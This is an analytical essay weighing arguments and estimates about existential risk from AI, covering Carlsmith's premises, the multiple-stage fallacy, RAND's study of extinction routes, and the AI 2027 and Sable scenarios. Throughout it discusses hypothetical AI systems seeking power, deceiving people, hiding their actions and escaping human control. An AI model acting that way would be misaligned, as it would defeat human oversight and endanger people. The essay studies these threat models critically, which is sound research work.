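Assuming that the ten routes are independent favours those who warn of the risk, because several AI routes probably share a requirement, such as somebody building a sufficiently capable system. If every route needs one shared condition with a probability of 30%, and each has an independent 5% chance of succeeding once that condition holds, the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is 0.3 × 40%, or about 12%. A hundred routes would raise the total to just under 30%, and no number of routes could raise it above 30%.

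The 5% is easy to misread. If it already includes the chance that the shared condition holds, each route must have a one in six chance when the condition holds, and the total is about 25%. Anyone who lists routes with percentages should therefore say whether each percentage assumes that the AI in question exists.

Real routes also overlap in other ways. In an earlier post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Sotala describes four ways for AIs to gain a decisive advantage and notes that they don't exclude one another, since an AI that had slowly accumulated power might also find a way to become far more powerful. *Scenarios and supporting arguments*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists four separate dangers: AI agents with bad goals, powerful technology in the hands of bad people, accidents, and destructive competition. All four require advanced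 AI. The same page lists as a counterargument the lack of concrete examples that seem plausible and realistic, which would weaken any claim to have dozens of routes.

Lists also magnify small errors. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that a long list of possibilities can inflate a probability, just as a long list of requirements can shrink one. Few people can tell a 1% chance of an unprecedented event from a 5% chance. If the true chance of each of the ten routes is 1%, the total is under 10%. A person who puts each at 5% is only four points too high on each route but gets a total of about 40%.

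### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to estimate the risk step by step is Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, made his premises general enough to cover many scenarios. They concern systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and that plan with an accurate understanding of what power would get them. He asked whether such systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 by seeking power in ways nobody intended.

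Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, how probable the same premises were. Carlsmith reports their combined figures from May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. In the table, each percentage assumes that all the rows above it have come true, and each running total is the product of the percentages up to and including that row.

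| Premise | Carlsmith | Running total | Superforecasters | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an acceptable cost | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
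| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith's probabilities for his premises multiply to about 5%, a figure he asks readers to hold lightly for several reasons. Using low or high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also felt that the picture was "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions are generally wrong. He adds that his friends and colleagues were heavily selected for worrying about the subject.

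In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate was now above 10%. The note gives no new figures for the premises, but 75%, 92%, 46%, 75%, 46% and 95% would give a total of just over 10%, and none of these is more than twelve points above his original figure. When six uncertain numbers are multiplied, small revisions in the same direction can double the result, so the doubling of his estimate in a year doesn't show that he learned anything dramatic.

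The step-by-step form is most useful for showing where people disagree, which bare percentages can't do. After three premises, the superforecasters' probability is 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. The two then diverge over what happens once dangerous systems are in use, especially over whether a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into a permanent loss of human control, which Carlsmith puts at 40% and the superforecasters at 5%. The disagreement in the last row is of a different kind, because whether such a loss would ruin humanity's future is, as Carlsmith says, largely a philosophical question. He lowered his confidence only somewhat after seeing their figures, because their written arguments had not persuaded him and their record on such distant questions is less proven.

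### The multiple stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks that nobody should estimate anything this way. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, he gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each, which makes less than 2% overall. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. On Silver's figures, he should then have had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at about 75%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of the argument, concedes that a low figure in August may have been reasonable. It objects to the implied claim that a candidate who had already passed four stages would still have only a 50% chance at each of the last two.

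Yudkowsky describes three mistakes that make the result too low when people multiply the probabilities of a scenario's stages. They fail to imagine a world in which all the earlier stages have happened, so they give the later ones too low a probability. They treat stages as necessary when there are ways around them. And they avoid extreme probabilities, so adding stages can push any conclusion toward zero. Somebody who never goes above 80% for a single stage can't get above about 26% with six stages, or about 11% with ten, whatever the evidence. He adds that a motivated skeptic will be tempted to list more stages.

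The first mistake can be very large. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless, in which case each of six steps toward a disaster has a 90% chance, or careful, in which case each has a 30% chance. If we don't know which world we are in, each step has a 60% chance, and multiplying six of these gives about 5%. But the disaster happens in about 53% of careless worlds and almost no careful ones, so its probability is about 27%. Once five steps have happened, the world is almost certainly careless, and the sixth step has about a 90% chance. The sixth number in the multiplication should therefore be about 90%, not the 60% estimated before any of the steps had happened.

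The superforecasters' 5% for the fifth premise raises this question. Anyone who answers it has to picture a world where AI systems have already caused more than a trillion dollars of damage, despite any earlier warnings. Governments in that world are probably worse at controlling AI than governments in general, but the damage might finally make them act. Carlsmith considered both possibilities and thought that by then "things are looking dire".

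When asked directly for the probability that all six premises are true, the superforecasters said 1%, five times the 0.2% obtained by multiplying their median estimates for the individual premises. Yudkowsky would expect a gap in this direction, but it is weak evidence because the median for each premise may come from a different person, and the product of the medians need not match what anyone in the group believed.

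Carlsmith knew of the charge and tested it by compressing his argument into three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. He also restated it as an argument that humanity will be fine. He doubted that this removed much of the bias, since he was already used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep his figures consistent. But he noted that a short argument can hide how many conditions its conclusion depends on, and that some events really do depend on many conditions. He accepted that a catastrophe could occur without all his premises, for example if people built such systems out of scientific curiosity rather than because of strong incentives. His 5% is therefore a lower bound even for the danger he was estimating, and he would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

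Yudkowsky overstates his case by calling this a fallacy. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct by definition, and the three mistakes are in choosing the numbers. One famous failed forecast is weak evidence that the method usually fails, particularly when a critic picked it after the event. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project recalled that the top forecasters there broke questions into stages all the time. Yudkowsky's criticism is a good reason to check a staged estimate against a direct one, but not to discard the staged one or assume that the true figure must be high.

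### Which outcome needs the long chain

Soares made a deeper objection when he reviewed Carlsmith's report in 2021, and in an essay the next year he argued that ruin from AGI is likely and disjunctive. In his view, it is survival that requires many things to go right. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, which Rob Bensinger wrote in 2023, repeats the claim and includes Jack Rabuck's diagnosis of the disagreement between Dwarkesh Patel and Yudkowsky in their four-hour podcast interview. According to Rabuck, Patel thought of the end of humanity as a chain with many links, any of which might break and save everyone, while Yudkowsky thought of humanity's survival as the chain.

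Multiplying probabilities can make either ruin or survival look unlikely. If survival needs six things, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, its probability is about 26%, and the probability of ruin is about 74%. Here the tendency to avoid extreme figures inflates the risk, because a pessimist can always think of one more thing that has to go right. *Eli’s review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* makes the related complaint that Carlsmith's framing is about avoiding a catastrophe when it should be about reaching a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. A world could reach 2070 intact and still face a risk of catastrophe every year.

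Which picture is right depends on facts about the world, and we can test the pictures one step at a time by asking what follows if a step fails. If nobody can build the systems in Carlsmith's first premise, the danger he describes can't arise, so the skeptics' picture is right in that case. If researchers can build them but don't know how to make them safe, the answer depends on whether anyone will use them anyway. Soares expects that someone will, but Carlsmith puts a good deal of weight on regulation, liability and fear of personal harm, as well as on ordinary testing, which would reveal many problems in advance unless the systems hid them.

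### The argument from checkpoints

Those who reject the disjunctive picture often point out that people would get several chances to intervene. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* collects versions of this reply. The psychologist Steven Pinker's is the shortest: the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. The researcher Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and chips, and would have reason to preserve them until the economy was fully automated, which gives humanity many occasions to reconsider. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. (By 2023 Schmidt himself was worried about existential risk from AI, though mainly through misuse.)

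The argument is that a dangerous superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints and people could intervene at each one, so they can prevent the catastrophe. The paper finds this much less convincing for checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists. By definition, it would be better than people at planning and persuasion, and it would expect them to try to switch it off. The decision whether to build one is a more promising checkpoint, but people would have to recognize that a system is dangerous before it is finished, and then cooperate. The paper notes that new abilities in AI models have been hard to predict, and that no leading company joined the six-month pause the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. That refusal is weak evidence of how companies and governments would behave after a visible disaster.

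As the paper states it, the argument concludes only that people can stop a catastrophe. That doesn't make one improbable, since people could have prevented many things that happened. But checkpoints do lower the risk whenever there is some chance that people will use them. If there are five, and people have a 50% chance of stopping the process at each regardless of what happened at the others, a catastrophe happens only about 3% of the time. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats every staged estimate as a trick, because leaving out a real opportunity to stop the process makes the risk look too high.

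The weak point is the assumption that the chance of intervention at each checkpoint is the same "regardless of what happened at the others". The same companies and governments would face most of the checkpoints, under the same competitive pressure. If there is a 50% chance that institutions always act in time and a 50% chance that they never do, the chance of intervention at any one checkpoint is still 50%, but the chance that the catastrophe gets past all of them is 50% instead of 3%. The truth is presumably somewhere in between. A skeptic who relies on checkpoints therefore needs some that fail for different reasons, such as a technical test that works even if regulators are unwilling to act, or a regulator who can act without relying on the company's test.

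### What refuting one scenario does to the total

The table shows how the total changes if a critic proves one of the ten equal routes impossible, first when the routes are independent and then when they share the condition that has a 30% probability.

| What the critic proves | Independent routes | With a shared condition |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 40% | 12% |
| One route can't work | 37% | 11% |
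| A step that six of the routes need can't happen | 19% | 6% |

Refuting one route lowers the total by three points or by one, and anyone who defends the disjunctive picture should concede at least that. The total can fall much further if the routes are unequal. With one route at 30% and nine at 1% each, the total is about 36%, and without the largest route it is under 9%. Critics should therefore address the scenario that its defenders consider the strongest, rather than the weakest one.

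If the same people proposed all ten routes and the critic finds an elementary mistake in their favorite, it would be reasonable to trust the other nine less. If those nine are independent and each drops from 5% to 4%, the chance that at least one works falls to about 31%.

Closing a route by policy is different from proving that it can't work, because the policy can make other routes more likely. The essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that measures against one scenario can amplify another. Restricting the most capable models to governments and trusted parties may reduce some dangers, but a risk such as concentration of power calls for wider distribution and more transparency. If a law closes one of the ten independent routes and doubles the chance of another from 5% to 10%, the total stays at about 40%.

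None of Carlsmith's six premises specifies how AI systems would take power. A critic can therefore refute a particular scenario without changing any of his probabilities, unless the flaw also affects the other ways for AI systems to take power. An engineer could lower his total without discussing any scenario. If the engineer found a reliable way to make such systems safe, and this cut the probability of the third premise from 40% to 10%, the total would fall from 5.1% to 1.3%.

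## Attempts to write out a route to extinction

Carlsmith kept his premises general so that they would cover many routes. Others have tried to describe specific routes, and the most methodical attempt came from skeptics. In May 2025 Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who had proposed a study of whether AI could cause human extinction, published the results with his colleagues Lathrop and Moon as *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The two best-known narrative attempts, *AI 2027* and a story about an AI called Sable, come from people who think the danger is real.

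### RAND's three routes

Forecasters often put the chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10%. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that his team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician doubted that such figures help policymakers. They instead examined whether and how an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try.

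They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for an AI to kill all of them with any tool it might have. To try to disprove this, they took three dangers that many people already regard as existential (nuclear war, pathogens and climate change) and looked at how an AI might exploit each.

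The RAND researchers found the nuclear route the least convincing. Nine countries hold more than 12,000 warheads, but even if an AI could launch them all, the researchers thought some people would most likely survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. There are too few warheads to hit everyone or contaminate all usable farmland, and the explosions would throw up less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the RAND report at length, the researchers found no plausible way for an AI to overcome the existing constraints and cause extinction by this route.

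Pathogens were harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive (0.01% of about 8.2 billion), and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could eventually repopulate the Earth. To leave fewer than 3,000, a disease would have to kill more than 99.99996%. It would also have to infect nearly everyone, since a disease that killed everyone it infected but missed one person in 10,000 would still leave more than 800,000 alive. The team judged that near-total lethality was probably achievable, so the main obstacle was infecting enough people. Some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, and an AI would have to kill those people too. The researchers could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but they could not rule it out.

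In the climate scenario, Vermeer's team concluded that an AI could not cause extinction by speeding up ordinary global warming, because people would move, to the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases are far more potent than carbon dioxide, and enough of them would leave nowhere on Earth for people to live. In the RAND report, as quoted by The Sociable, the researchers call this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but add that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it. So of the three scenarios, the one that came closest to refuting the hypothesis was also the one where they had the most trouble finding a role for AI. The gases are dangerous whether or not anybody builds a superintelligence, and Vermeer recommends restricting them, along with cutting nuclear arsenals and improving pandemic surveillance.

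The researchers also concluded that an AI would fail on any of these routes unless it had four things: the objective of causing extinction, control over the key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. The last is necessary because any survivors would still have to be killed after society had collapsed. Vermeer adds that somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident, since developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous and have seen systems scheme and deceive. He concludes that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about, but that it is "not absurd" to say AI could do it.

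The first requirement is the most disputable. Vermeer says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, which seems right for the three routes his team chose, since each takes long and deliberate work. But the machines in Soares's argument and Bostrom's paper clip story have goals other than extinction. If such a machine kills people because they obstruct its plans, extinction is one of its objectives in RAND's sense, although only as a means. If people die because their habitat disappears, no step is aimed at killing them. The RAND study does not cover this second possibility, so it is not evidence against it.

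The researchers also judged each route separately, though they concede that a capable adversary would realistically combine several, and that a much smaller human population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. They write that the risk of extinction could be high even after a disaster that left enough people to rebuild. This makes the 800,000 figure less reassuring. A few thousand survivors may be enough to revive the species in good conditions, but they would be living in the aftermath of whatever killed everyone else.

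### How "conclusively" sets the bar

One good scenario would have refuted the RAND hypothesis, but the word "conclusively" makes this test much harder to meet than it seems. A conclusive scenario has to show that an AI could overcome every obstacle, including people's efforts to stop it, using systems that do not exist yet. Hardly any claim about future technology could meet this standard, even if it were true.

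Failing to prove conclusively that AI could cause extinction is very weak evidence against the risk, because a search would probably miss a real route. If a small team had a 5% chance of conclusively proving a real risk and no chance of proving an unreal one, its failure would lower a 10% probability that the risk is real to about 9.5%.

Vermeer's team also could not have refuted the opposite hypothesis, that nobody can show conclusively that AI is safe from causing extinction, because they could not rule out the pathogen route. The headlines "RAND could not show that AI can kill everyone" and "RAND could not show that AI can't kill everyone" would therefore both be accurate.

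The weaker findings are more informative because the researchers began as skeptics. They expected people to be too numerous and spread out for any tool an AI could use to kill everyone, but they reported that two of their three routes remained at least partly open. They deserve some extra credit for reporting evidence against their own expectations. Still, they found only that extinction is plausible, and they gave no probability.

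Counting only total extinction sets a different bar. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment people live in, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. People's ability to learn about the threat and respond to it would also have to be insufficient. By this measure, a disaster that killed 99.99% of humanity would not count as extinction if the survivors could sustain themselves and reproduce.

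Extinction is the right measure for Hubinger's claim that AI could kill all humans, but not for fears about other existential outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization and permanent disempowerment as separate endpoints. Disempowerment might happen without any disaster, as in the gradual enfeeblement that some researchers fear.

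For the endings that do begin with a disaster, Sienicki and Sienicki set out a sequence. Something goes wrong with an AI or its use, this has serious effects in the physical world, the effects spread, attempts to intervene fail, civilization suffers a catastrophe, and then preservation or recovery fails as well. They argue that each transition needs its own evidence, because evidence for one does not automatically support the rest. The break-in by OpenAI's agents is evidence about the beginning of such a sequence, while Vermeer's team worked almost entirely on the end. Neither provides much evidence about the middle, where people notice that something is wrong and try to stop it.

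### An AI that is already in control

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to inform the public about these dangers, published a critical reply soon after the study came out. It objected that the researchers gave no reason why a future AI would use only nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate, and that they had in effect tried to predict the plans of something much smarter than themselves. Its main objection was that the relevant bar is loss of control, which is much lower than killing everyone directly. Ruling a population rarely requires killing all of it. The nonprofit pointed out that the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the population. An AI that had taken control in a similar way could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

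One reader objected that this changes the standard. RAND had deliberately considered only techniques that could cause extinction, the reader argued, and an AI's control over people does not make the world's warheads more numerous or more deadly.

Both have a point. RAND's findings about nuclear weapons and ordinary warming rest on physics, so they hold no matter who is in charge. But the other obstacles RAND identified depend on people being free to resist, and would change a good deal if people weren't.

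| What the AI needs | If people can still stop it | If it is already in control |
|---|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | Needed | Still needed |
| Control of key physical systems | It must gain this against resistance | It has this |
| The ability to persuade people and hide its actions | Needed throughout the preparations | Mostly unnecessary |
| The ability to run without human maintainers | Needed before society collapses | Needed eventually, with time to prepare |

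So the reply bears on RAND's question. Isolated communities, for instance, are a serious obstacle to an attack that has to succeed within months, but they would be much less of one to an AI that had centuries to find them.

Because there is no deadline, even a small annual risk adds up. Suppose that an AI in control has a 0.1% chance each year of wiping people out, for whatever reason. Over a thousand years, the chance of extinction is about 63% if people never regain control. If they have a 1% chance of regaining it each year, extinction comes first only about 9% of the time. The nonprofit's argument depends mostly on its view that people probably wouldn't regain control once they had lost it.

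Its other weak point is how the AI would take control to begin with. Rotterdam is an odd example, because the Germans had already invaded with an army and the Dutch could expect most of their people to survive the occupation. Germany also bombed London for months from September 1940, and Britain did not surrender. The Dutch surrender shows that a small number of deaths can be enough to break resistance, but not that this is usual or that an AI without an army could get the same result. The nonprofit suggests that an AI might also persuade or pay people, and it concedes that all this is speculative and that arithmetic won't settle it.

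Sienicki and Sienicki offer a way of thinking about this earlier step, which they call the capability–control gap. At any time *t* it is

G(*t*) = C_AI(*t*) − C_control(*t*),

where the first term stands for what AI systems can do that matters, and the second for the combined ability of developers, governments and institutions to understand, limit and interrupt them. If the first grows faster than the second, the gap widens. Sienicki and Sienicki are careful to add that neither term has an agreed unit, and that a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin of safety. An unchanged gap may also already be dangerous. The formula therefore can't tell anyone when control would be lost, although it does make clear that the answer depends on human institutions as much as on AI.

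### A forecast and an illustration

RAND's team tried to find a route to extinction and test it. *AI 2027* and the Sable story each narrate one from start to finish, but for different purposes.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, and his coauthors presented *AI 2027* as their best guess at how events would go, not as a recommendation. They have since explained that when they published it, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI to arrive, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In the darker of its two endings, an AI called Consensus-1 covers more and more of the planet with factories and solar panels, finds that people are in the way, and kills them in 2030.

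Yudkowsky and Soares had a more modest purpose for the Sable scenario in their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It is the second of the book's three parts, which SuperSummary's study guide lists as "One Extinction Scenario". The story begins in the near future, when a company called Galvanic finishes training a new reasoning model, Sable, and it ends with human extinction after a global pandemic. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2025) describes this part as a science fiction story, with appropriate caveats that it is only an example and that nobody can know how things would really go.

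Because of this difference, the same criticism can be fair to one story and unfair to the other. If 2027 passes without anything like an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster), that will count against *AI 2027* as a forecast but not against Sable, which gives no date. But an illustration that no event could contradict is also weak evidence that anything like it will happen. It can at most show that a route is plausible, and only if specialists look for a step that couldn't happen and don't find one.

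*Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists the changes that the video channel AI in Context made when it retold the story. The makers cut some plot points to fit the story and the book's main arguments into 40 minutes, and made other changes to bring Sable closer to existing systems. In the book, for example, Sable reasons in long strings of numbers that people can't read, while today's leading models reason in ordinary language. The makers thought that models could plausibly acquire such abilities within a few years. If the story still works without them, that mildly supports the book's case, because it suggests that the plot doesn't depend on one speculative invention. The support is only mild because obstacles are much easier to remove from a script than to overcome in practice.

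The book had a mixed reception even among people who share its authors' concerns. Clara Collier reviewed it critically in Asterisk Magazine and insisted that details matter. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply by an admirer of the book (the letters are the initials of its title), agrees with her on that point but on little else. It also describes online arguments about topics ranging from scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as developers use more data and computing power, to the speed of neurons. These disputes are about how capable an AI could become and how soon, and they don't settle whether Sable could do what it does at the end of the story.

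A real event affected at least one reader more than the story did. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is a personal account by someone who read Yudkowsky's warnings in 2022 and found them intellectually convincing but did little about them. The writer later preferred more moderate accounts of AI risk, was "distinctly underwhelmed" by the book, and first felt the danger as real after a swarm of AI agents made the news. One person's reaction is weak evidence about readers in general, but a story offered as an illustration should be judged largely by whether it makes the danger imaginable, and this one did not do so for this reader.

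### What the authors said a year later

About a year after the book came out, Soares restated its thesis in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* without relying on the Sable scenario. He claims that if anyone builds AI smarter than humans with anything like current techniques, the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth will die. This is less absolute than the book's title. He adds that a "slightly weaker" version has become mainstream among AI researchers, the view that rushing to build superintelligence carries at least a 10% chance of extinction. The two claims differ more than he suggests, because someone who puts the risk at 10% could consistently regard Sable's ending as improbable.

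Kokotajlo has become more confident about dates. He and his colleagues had moved their estimates to later years, but in the autumn of 2026 he wrote that the intelligence explosion would unfortunately come "in 2027 after all", as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). On November 10 the AI Futures Project published an update, which Wennerberg's *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026) takes as its starting point. The project now expects that, on the current path, companies will have an AI in 2027 that can match the work of a leading laboratory's research staff, and it thinks this would put humanity in a very bad position.

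Some evidence supports the first part of that forecast. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks. They reported on November 5 that AI development there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic removed the most important data before publication, saying competitors could use it, so outsiders can't check the result. Mother Jones quotes a skeptic who complained that the report "is missing too much".

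If the result is right, it would show that Kokotajlo and his coauthors understood how AI research would develop, which would be a reason to take their other judgments more seriously. But faster research at Anthropic is evidence for the early chapters of *AI 2027* and hardly bears on the killing in 2030. Some of the most alarmed people treat that last step as obvious. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks that after such a feedback loop, AI systems could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". She may be right, but measuring how quickly researchers work doesn't test that claim.

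The numbers that circulated in response to the update also don't distinguish extinction from other disasters. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote that there was maybe a 20% chance that within a year AI misalignment would keep people from going about their lives normally, because they were dead, enslaved or suffering from collateral damage such as a major war. Someone could accept this figure while thinking that nearly all of it comes from events most people would survive, though readers could easily take it for a 20% chance of extinction. Wennerberg believes that the researchers are sincere, but he thinks Shlegeris buries the warning in dry qualifications and Hubinger announced the possible end of humanity like a fun fact. He also reports that the tech critic Paris Marx regards the whole subject as a "science fictional storyline" that makes AI companies' products look more powerful.

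### Hurrying through the killing

Kaveh (2026), a physicist who also writes science fiction, attacks the ending most directly in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*. He complains that people who predict extinction think they need to prove only that superintelligence is possible and that it could be misaligned. He says they then assume it would have thousands of reasons to kill nearly everyone and thousands of easy ways to do it, so they spend tens of thousands of words on computer science and two or three vague paragraphs on the killing. Kaveh has always assumed that superintelligence is possible. He wants to know whether, how and why it would cause extinction, and *AI 2027* is his main example of a scenario that barely addresses this.

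He is right about how the story is written. The passage that Wennerberg quotes from *AI 2027* covers the killing and its aftermath in three sentences, and it deals with all the survivors, including people in bunkers and on submarines, in half of one. Isolated survivors were the main obstacle that RAND's team of professional skeptics found when it studied the pathogen route, so *AI 2027* says the least about the step that the team considered the hardest.

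Writers have respectable reasons to keep such a passage short. They may not want to help anyone carry out what it describes, and they may think that the outcome is settled long before that point. Neither reason applies to much of what Kaveh asks about. How much material an AI would have to move across the world to build its factories, and how many years that would take, are ordinary industrial planning questions that somebody could answer in public without giving away a method of killing anyone.

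Kaveh's first claim about logistics is that nobody could prepare a synchronized attack across the whole world without being caught. He calls the logistics impossible, but that is as much an assertion as the "easily" he objects to. Large secret projects have had mixed success. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and most Americans knew nothing about it until 1945, but Soviet spies did. Most of the preparation in *AI 2027* also happens in the open. Factories spread across the prairies in plain view, and people allow them because by then they rely on the AI. Only the last stage would have to be hidden. Kaveh's objection is stronger against a story like Sable's, in which an AI begins without anyone's permission.

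His other claim, which is stronger, is that building a machine civilization takes a long time because supply chains can't be copied overnight as software can. For the same reason, he rejects comparing the physical world to a chessboard, where the better player always finds a way to win. To see how long it might take, suppose an AI begins with a million robots and needs a billion before it can do without people. That takes ten doublings. If the number of robots doubles every year, an AI that starts in 2027 gets there in 2037. To finish by the end of 2030, it would have to double the number about every five months, and mines, power stations and transport would have to expand to support each new generation of robots.

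A long construction period would make the date in *AI 2027* wrong and give people more time to notice and object. It wouldn't by itself make the ending impossible, since an AI that people still trusted could wait until 2037 or later. Kaveh's argument therefore supports the first half of his title much better than it supports "Probably Ever". Both sides can also check the argument by watching how fast AI-run factories grow. If their output starts to double every few months, the skeptics will have lost their best argument about timing. If it grows at the pace of ordinary industry, a scenario that ends in 2030 will look wrong well before then.

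## Predicting the outcome without predicting the steps

Kaveh is answering an old argument when he says that the physical world is not a chessboard. A beginner who plays the best chess program in the world can't predict its moves, but she can be nearly certain that she will lose. Many people who warn about superintelligence think humanity would be in her position. If they are right, Soares has good reason to say that the details are irrelevant, and a flaw in any particular scenario matters much less than it seems to.

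The idea began as a problem in writing fiction. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge wanted to follow an early story with one about the first human with amplified intelligence. He tried something similar, and the editor John Campbell rejected it: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to accept that a writer would have to be as clever as a much greater mind to work out what it would do, so extrapolation breaks down at that point.

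Yudkowsky developed this into an argument about forecasting. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If its programmers had been able to predict its exact moves, they could have played as well as it did by making those moves themselves. To build a machine that played better than they could, they had to give up predicting its moves. They still knew it would try to win, and as it grew stronger, they could be more confident that it would win but less confident about its next move. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this state of mind after Vinge, although Yudkowsky rejects the idea that people can know nothing about a mind greater than their own.

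### Where the 95% comes from

The reasoning uses a standard rule of probability. If *W* means that the program wins and *a* stands for each move it might make, then

P(*W*) = Σ P(*a*) × P(*W* | *a*).

The probability that the program wins is the sum, over all its possible moves, of the probability of each move times the probability of a win given that move. Suppose the beginner thinks the program has 100 equally likely moves, and that it would go on to win 95% of the time after any of them. The sum is 100 × 0.01 × 0.95, or 95%. She is 95% sure she will lose, even though she gives no single move more than a 1% chance. The forecast changes little if she is wrong about a few of the moves. If ten of the 100 would win only half the time, it drops to about 90%.

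Nobody disputes the formula, but it doesn't supply the 95%. Yudkowsky shows this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Before each move, the beginner writes down how likely she thinks Deep Blue is to make each possible move, and RandomBlue then picks one at random with those probabilities. Her predictions of the next move are the same for both opponents, yet she should expect to lose to Deep Blue and to have a much easier game against RandomBlue. The difference is in P(*W* | *a*), because a move that looks bad to her probably has a strength she missed if Deep Blue chose it, but is probably just bad if RandomBlue did.

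Unpredictability is therefore not evidence of danger. A random number generator is as unpredictable as a superintelligence. The beginner expects to lose to Deep Blue because she has evidence of its skill. Anyone who applies the argument to AI needs comparable evidence for the second factor in the formula.

### What the forecast needs

People know a chess program's goal, have measured how much better it plays than they do, and can see that the rules leave it enough freedom to use its skill. All three are harder to establish for a superintelligence.

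Deep Blue's programmers gave it the goal of winning, but nobody knows what goal a future superintelligence would have. Yudkowsky replies that the prediction doesn't require knowing the exact goal. If people found an alien machine that was very good at collecting and distributing energy, they could infer that somebody had designed it for a purpose without knowing what the purpose was. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and materials, so he expects a superintelligence would acquire them.

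Predicting extinction takes a further step. A chess program wins by checkmate, often while the loser still has half her pieces. A beginner playing against it can be sure she will lose without knowing whether her left rook will survive. People who predict extinction have to show that human lives are like the king, which the winner must trap, and not like the rook. Soares tries to show this by arguing that such an AI would by default make the world uninhabitable for people. The Existential Risk Observatory remarks that ruling a population rarely requires killing all of it, which is a reason for doubt, at least while the ruler has some use for people.

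Elo ratings measure skill in chess. A player who leads by *d* points has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), which is about 95% for a lead of 500 points. These ratings are based on the results of many games, but there is no record of contests between AI and humanity for control of the world. *The Problem* (2024), from Soares's institute, MIRI, relies on records from narrower contests. It reports that within a year, AI went from never winning a Go match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. A later system, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player in three days.

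These results are good evidence that AI doesn't have to stop at the human level. But a rating only measures how well a player does against the kind of opponents it has faced. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program by exploiting a weakness that another computer program had found. The Go program was far stronger than he was by any ordinary measure, so anyone relying on that alone would have predicted the wrong winner.

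**Freedom of action.** Yudkowsky (2015) acknowledges a limit in *Cognitive uncontainability*. A novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but she knows it won't reach out and upset the board. A simple enough game also leaves no room for superior skill. A superintelligence couldn't beat a careful ten-year-old at tic-tac-toe, because the child can learn to play it perfectly. *The bullseye framework*, an essay against AI doom, argues that eight billion human beings are general intelligences incapable of dominating the world, and that a very smart AI might also fail if people kept it locked in a box or other AIs opposed it.

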